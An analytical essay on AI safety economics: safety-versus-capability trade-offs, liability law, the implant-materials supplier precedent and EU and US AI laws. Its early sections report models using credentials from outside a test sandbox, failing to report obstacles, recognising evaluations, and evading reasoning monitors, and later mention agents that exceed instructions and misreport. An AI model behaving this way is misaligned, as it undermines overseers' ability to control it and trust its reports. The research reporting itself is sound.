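OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its rivals did not have to slow down, and Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to do so. OpenAI has since proposed rules under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. It argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

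The theory of commitment devices predicts this request from a firm that wants to be careful but fears its rivals. A firm might also make it after paying for its own safeguards, so that rivals would have to bear the same cost. The proposal doesn't set the first threshold, so it isn't yet clear whether it would require more than the leading developers already do.

### When a newer model does as well or better on safety

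Other releases seem to show no trade-off. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (2026) reports that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI released them anyway, so it evidently does not require a new model to match the old one on every test. It substantially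 reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding product, by adding instructions. OpenAI was acting there as both developer and specialist, and it fixed in the product part of a problem it had left in the model.

Safety and performance can both improve even when each makes the other more expensive, because AI companies spend more with each generation. Joint improvement therefore does not show that the interaction cost is zero or negative. In the basic market with an interaction cost of 0.5, the finished product has 0.33 of each attribute. If customers start paying twice as much for both, it has 0.67 of each, although the interaction cost is unchanged.

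The scores may also overstate how safe the models are, because a model that can detect a test might behave better in tests than in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. A measured misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaves in 31% of the situations it takes to be real. This is an extreme case, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

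*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found more signs of test awareness than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If awareness rises with capability, a falling rate of bad behaviour could be partly due to models getting better at recognising tests.

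### Decisions that outsiders don't see

The public record is a biased sample of companies' decisions. A company that weakens a safeguard to meet a launch date has little reason to announce it, while one that cancels a launch over safety concerns may get credit for doing so. Some restraint also goes unreported, such as when a developer filters its training data. The known cases therefore can't show how often companies choose safety over performance.

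They also do not establish why a company made a choice. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Someone who saw only the slower release might have taken it for the company's own caution. News of the GPT-6.1 decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet the US President. Moonshot made its cut a few months after the White House accused it of using banned chips. The safety reasons may still have been true, but a profit-maximising firm under political pressure might have acted in the same way.

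There is also no version of GPT-6.1 that OpenAI trained identically except for the trait that caused the trouble, so a comparison with GPT-6 can't separate the effect of that trait from the other differences between the two models. Moonshot's uncut model avoids this problem, but only for one ability and on a test that Moonshot designed and scored.

### Do customers pay for safety?

The price of safety determines how much safety firms provide without a law and how far a weak floor can reduce that amount. There is little evidence on this price. Researchers can survey buyers about whether they would pay more for a safer product, but the answers measure stated preference, and saying yes doesn't commit a buyer to paying. To measure revealed preference, researchers would need to observe customers buying one of several products that differ in safety and price but are otherwise similar. None of the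 releases described here offers that choice.

The closest thing to market evidence on the price of safety is OpenAI's decision not to bill customers for its 20% monitoring overhead. The decision does not show whether that price is zero or positive. OpenAI may have made it because customers would not pay for the monitoring, or because much of the monitoring covers training and internal research, which customers never use. OpenAI could also still recover the cost through its general prices.

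Who suffers the harm probably matters more. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, the customer's own work suffers, so a business has a direct reason to pay for a model without GPT-6.1's faults. When a model helps a criminal break into a company, the victim may have no connection with the developer or its customers. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, and it made no difference whether Hugging Face was a customer. It is reasonable to expect customers to pay more for safety that protects their own work than for safety that protects outsiders.

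Some customers may place a negative value on a safeguard. A security team that needs to find flaws in its own software gets more from a model without restrictions on hacking, and might pay to have them lifted. Vetted programmes such as Daybreak serve this demand. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT-6 Rosalind, the life sciences model, costs three times as much as its predecessor. That difference doesn't isolate what users would pay for fewer restrictions, because the newer model may also be more capable.

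### Who does the safety work

The central model has one developer and one specialist. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divides the work among four groups: developers, companies that host and run models, companies that offer them to the public, and users. It proposes that governments require each group to secure the systems it controls. This requirement would apply to developers as well as their customers, so it is closer to the joint floors that can benefit both firms than to a floor on the product alone. But a specialist that controls a system may still be unable to find a weakness that came with the general model.

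With a closed model, the developer's work continues after the sale. OpenAI looks across accounts for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy its models and misbehaviour by the models, and it can act against the users involved. In the central economic model, the developer contributes once and the specialist moves last. A developer that keeps monitoring can respond to a careless specialist, but only when the carelessness creates a danger it checks for. A summary that leaves out an allergy would probably not set off any of those checks, so the medical firm still has to catch the omission.

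With an open-weight model, much more of the continuing work falls to whoever deploys it. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The Kimi K3 licence lets firms modify and redistribute the model, and the conditions TechInformed describes are commercial. Some hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products must carry its branding.

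Advice and licence terms of this kind assign tasks but do not settle who pays when something goes wrong. That can depend on indemnities, often negotiated privately, in which one firm promises to cover another's losses. Unlike a fixed share of revenue, an indemnity from the developer would give it a reason to prevent accidents, though in Tsoy's model shifting liability this way would only raise access fees.

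## What existing laws show, in AI and in other industries

Product liability law, which long predates AI regulation, lets people injured by a defective product sue the company responsible, and economists have measured how firms responded. The law makes accidents more expensive for firms but sets no minimum level of safety, so in the central model's terms it works more like a higher price of safety than like a floor.

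### One firm choosing safety and novelty

Liability can discourage research by making new products riskier to launch, but it can also encourage research by giving firms a reason to look for safer designs. Viscusi and Moore (1993) examined both effects in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*. In their theory, a single manufacturer chooses how safe and how novel to make its product. If neither choice affects the cost of the other, higher liability leads the firm to spend more on safety and leaves novelty unchanged. Floors likewise leave performance unchanged in the model by Laufer and colleagues when the interaction cost is zero and the specialist stays profitable.

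That result changes if customers buy more of a safer product, because each improvement in novelty then earns more. In Lin and Zhang (2019), *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, the firm's development cost is

½aN² + ½bS² + kNS

where N is novelty, S is safety and k is the interaction cost. If D is the uncompensated harm that a failure does to the customer, higher liability makes the product more novel when k is below D/2, and makes customers better off when k is below aD. Suppose a and D are 1 and b is 2. At an interaction cost of 0.7, tougher liability makes products less novel, but customers still gain because the extra safety is worth more to them. At 1.2, they lose.

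*Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a review of research on liability and AI, describes how Viscusi and Moore tested their theory on large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. They compared the expected cost of liability insurance with research spending as a share of sales. Research spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels but fell at very high ones. At the sample average, they found that liability raised research spending by 15%, for example from 2% of sales to 2.3%.

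Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, warns that cause and effect are hard to separate here. His work with Moore also found that industries with fast technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, so some of the correlation may arise because innovation raises liability costs. Research spending also isn't the same as safety. Viscusi cites an estimate by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that liability reforms, on balance, prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades.

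If the pattern carries over to AI, moderate legal pressure would not necessarily reduce a developer's research. But in this theory no one else can do the manufacturer's safety work, so the evidence can't show whether a developer would cut back on safety if the law required more of it from a specialist.

### How liability changes what firms invent

Liability also affects which technologies firms pursue. In a simple model in *Punishing Robots*, a firm chooses how hard to work on a new technology, N, that would replace its old one, O. Its best effort is

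(b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

where b is the profit from a technology before accidents, r is the chance that it injures someone, and H is the legal cost of an injury. Suppose the new technology would add 0.2 to profit and cut the chance of injury from 0.3 to 0.1. Doubling H from 0.5 to 1 raises the firm's effort from 0.3 to 0.4. If the new technology would instead raise the chance of injury to 0.4, the same change lowers effort from 0.15 to 0.1.

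Pressure on users can affect suppliers in the same way. Galasso and Luo describe their earlier finding that patents for medical devices fell by 15% when American states capped some damages for medical malpractice. Doctors apparently wanted risk-reducing devices less once they had less to fear from lawsuits. This is a reason not to assume that every duty on a specialist leads the developer to invest less in safety. If specialists want a safer AI model and will pay for it, as in Tsoy's economic model of competing firms, a duty on them can give the developer more reason to invest.

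### When lawsuits reached the suppliers of implant materials

Medical implants have a supply chain much like the one for AI. A large company makes a general-purpose material, and specialised firms turn it into heart valves or replacement joints. For decades, DuPont told implant makers that its materials were not meant for medical use and that implant makers had to rely on their own medical judgement.

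In the late 1980s, surgeons found that jaw implants made by Vitek were breaking up. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from supplying about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and about 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

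Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new devices by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They used 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants so that faults in those products wouldn't drive the result.

After 1990, the average implant category produced 36% fewer patents a year than it would have if it had kept pace with other devices (0.56 fewer than the expected 1.54). The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

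The loss of suppliers looks like an important cause of the fall in implant patents, though perhaps not the only one. Patients do not seem to have lost interest in implants, since hospital records showed no significant fall in implant procedures relative to others. Device makers' fear of being sued themselves does not seem to explain the whole fall either, because American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which sold in the same market but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States.

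Patents for the materials themselves did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. The journal version of the study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), reports the same contrast between devices and materials.

A calculation from the 2019 draft shows why a supplier might leave instead of charging more. Suppose the material costs nothing to make and a fraction 1 − p of device makers will buy it at a price of p. Without lawsuits, the supplier charges 0.5 and half of the device makers buy. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of l, the most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. A legal cost of 0.5 raises the price to 0.75, and only a quarter buy. Once l reaches 1, no price is profitable. The supplier loses little by leaving if nearly all of its revenue comes from other industries, as it did here.

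### The law that protected suppliers

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, which protects suppliers from liability as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and their material isn't defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers had also looked for other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. They estimate that the missing devices would have provided at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits, but this does not fully count the gains from fewer product failures.

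The case shows that putting the burden on an AI developer has a drawback that the central model mostly leaves out. That model has one developer and one specialist, so the developer leaves only when the whole business becomes unprofitable. A developer that serves many industries could instead drop the riskiest one. If lawsuits over clinical software became expensive enough, the developer might forbid medical use of its model, and even a very careful medical software firm would lose access to it.

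The analogy is weaker in other ways. AI developers may earn much more from medicine than DuPont earned from implants, so they would have more to lose by leaving. DuPont could also escape the lawsuits by giving up one use of its material. But many duties in AI law apply to a general-purpose model whatever its customers do with it, so refusing to sell to hospitals would not remove them. The study also uses patents to measure invention, so it doesn't show how the suppliers' departure affected patient safety.

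The 1998 Act also seems to support the opposite policy to the one the backfiring result suggests. Congress restored supply by freeing suppliers from responsibility for the finished product, while Laufer and colleagues warn against leaving the developer without a duty. Which policy fits depends on whether the supplier can do safety work that nobody else can. DuPont knew little about jaw surgery, so the device maker was better placed to test the implant. An AI developer knows things about its model's training and weaknesses that a specialist can't easily find out. A law like the 1998 Act could protect the developer when a specialist misuses a sound model, but keep the developer responsible for faults in the model.

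Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, find that these lawsuits reduce launches of new products, but not of other kinds of device. The lawsuits also appear to lead firms to develop safer devices. The effects may differ because a supplier that sells to every implant maker can affect all of them by leaving the market.

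### Who has duties under AI law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to both developers and specialists, but the two sets of duties do not yet apply together. The developers' duties began in August 2025. According to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models must meet requirements on documentation, copyright and training-data transparency. The European Commission says that developers of the most advanced models must also notify it and assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers on a very large scale.

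The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Specialists in high-risk fields were due to take on their own duties on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect a week earlier, amended the Act to delay these duties. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI inside products that already have their own safety rules has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. This group includes medical devices, so the maker of the notes tool may have until August 2028 if the tool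 counts as one. If it counts as ordinary office software, the high-risk duties may never apply.

American states have targeted different AI risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern catastrophic risks. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train very large models, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Colorado's 2024 law targets discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending. Colorado's legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it.

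The table gives Colorado's duties as they stood in the 2024 text, and New York's with the amendments agreed at signing.

| Law | Duties on the developer | Duties on the specialist | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation for all; risk assessment and reduction for the most advanced | None | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | None, unless it also sells the high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, suitable accuracy | December 2027 or August 2028 |
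| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | None | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | None | January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Usually none for a general model | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; documentation | Postponed to June 2026 |

The AI laws in California and New York exempt smaller developers from their main requirements, which could push customers towards less careful developers, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

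The penalties may be too small to make firms keep a commitment. In the basic market with floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product, a developer that ignored its own floor would gain about 0.22 in profit. A fine of 3% of its revenue would be about 0.02, so it wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company above the state's $500 million threshold. The Commission's power to order corrective measures probably matters more than its fines, because it can make a developer do the work it skipped.

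Enforcement also requires enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the Commission's AI Office would probably have too few staff and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### A required procedure is not a required level of safety

In the central model, the regulator sets a level of safety and every firm in the market meets it. Most of these laws instead require activities such as testing a model, documenting it, publishing a plan or reporting an accident. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer says the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

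This matters because the backfiring result depends on the specialist having to do more whenever the developer does less, and a fixed procedure doesn't require that. In the basic market, each firm adds 0.25 of safety. Suppose a law makes the specialist do clinical testing worth 0.35, whatever model it starts from. If the developer cuts its own work, the specialist still does 0.35, so the developer loses revenue just as it would without the law. The developer therefore keeps adding 0.25, and the product's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the law requires testing worth only 0.2, nothing changes, because the specialist already adds 0.25.

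Procedures can fail for other reasons. A firm may fill in the forms without making its product safer. Customers may treat a certificate as proof that a product is safe and stop paying for additional safety. If this lowered the price of safety from 1 to 0.8, firms in the basic market would reduce the safety they supply from 0.5 to 0.4. But disclosure could raise the price of safety, because a hospital that can compare two tools has more reason to pay for the safer one. The AI Act requires developers to give specialists information about a model's abilities and limits, which should make inherited weaknesses easier to find.

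Some duties are closer to a floor. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Colorado's 2024 text requires reasonable care. Neither sets a numerical threshold, but a specialist that starts from a worse model would probably have to do more to comply. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The later amendments drew on California's law, which has no such ban.

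California's law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. This makes their promises legally binding, but each developer decides what to promise and can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer to promise little.

### Where a weak floor on specialists could appear

Of these laws, Colorado's 2024 text comes closest to setting a floor for specialists alone. It defines a "developer" as a company that builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and its main duties apply to systems used for important decisions. For a hiring tool, the developer will usually be the specialist, and the maker of the general model may have no duty. Whether the floor is weak depends on how much specialists would do to prevent discrimination without it.

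The EU currently has the opposite arrangement. Developers already have duties, but most high-risk duties have yet to take effect. In the central model, a floor on the developer alone cannot make the product less safe. From December 2027 both firms will have duties, which looks like the arrangement that can benefit everyone, but there are two gaps.

The developer of a less advanced model has to document it but has no duty to reduce systemic risks. A specialist that builds a high-risk hiring tool on such a model will have to meet a safety standard, even though its supplier does not have to. Small, cheap models are often good enough for a narrow task, so this arrangement may be common.

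The other gap affects even the most advanced models, because the two firms' duties cover different kinds of safety. A developer can do a great deal to stop its model from helping with a biological attack and nothing to stop it from leaving allergies out of medical summaries. If the notes tool is a high-risk system, only the specialist will have to make the summaries accurate. The law then sets a minimum standard of accuracy for the finished product alone, and the developer's other duties don't prevent it from doing less to make its model accurate. Older laws on medical devices and consumer products may already have this effect, since they generally apply to whoever sells the finished product.

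Most of the EU's high-risk duties haven't started, so it is too early to tell whether developers will respond to them by cutting safety work. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice and that its AI Office has held compliance talks with them. This shows that developers are cooperating with procedures, but not how much safety work they would have done without the law.

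The EU's two start dates could provide a better test. For eight months, high-risk duties will apply to hiring tools but not to medical devices, so researchers could compare how much developers do to make their models reliable for each use. If that work fell only for hiring, it would be evidence of backfiring. But developers already know both dates, so some might change their plans before either arrives, and much of their safety work isn't specific to one use.

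Evidence from the implant industry doesn't settle the question either. DuPont left medical testing to device makers while courts generally held device makers responsible, as the backfiring result predicts. But DuPont knew less about implants than the device makers did, so it might have left the testing to them under any law.

### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

A law that does little for safety now might still make a better law possible later. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but supports weaker rules in the meantime. Mandatory tests and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour. Monitoring could give governments the information they would need for a stricter law. Politicians who have passed one AI law may find the next one easier to accept.

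A minor bill could also have the opposite effect, because politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem and campaigners may work on it when they could have worked on a major one. Dickens found the evidence inconclusive. The most rigorous research he cites is a 1983 review of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The review found mixed results, and legislatures may not behave like individuals.

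Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that AI laws grow stricter once they are passed. The EU's first major amendment to the AI Act postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and Colorado postponed its AI law before it took effect. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the EU amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, which made the law stricter in that respect.

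The backfiring result doesn't count against most of what Dickens supports. He uses "weak" to mean light-touch, while Laufer and colleagues use it for a floor at or below the level that firms would reach anyway. Most of his examples are duties on developers to test, publish or report. These duties may achieve little, but they don't enable the developer to leave its work to a specialist. The two arguments conflict only over a weak safety standard for finished products. Dickens's reasoning might favour such a standard as a first step, but in the central model it could reduce safety in the meantime.

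In the model, a product floor that backfires cuts the specialist's profit, so specialists would have a strong reason to campaign for duties on developers. The developer would prefer a higher floor on the product and none on itself. A weak rule could therefore lead both firms to support a stricter one, though they would disagree about which of them should have to meet it.
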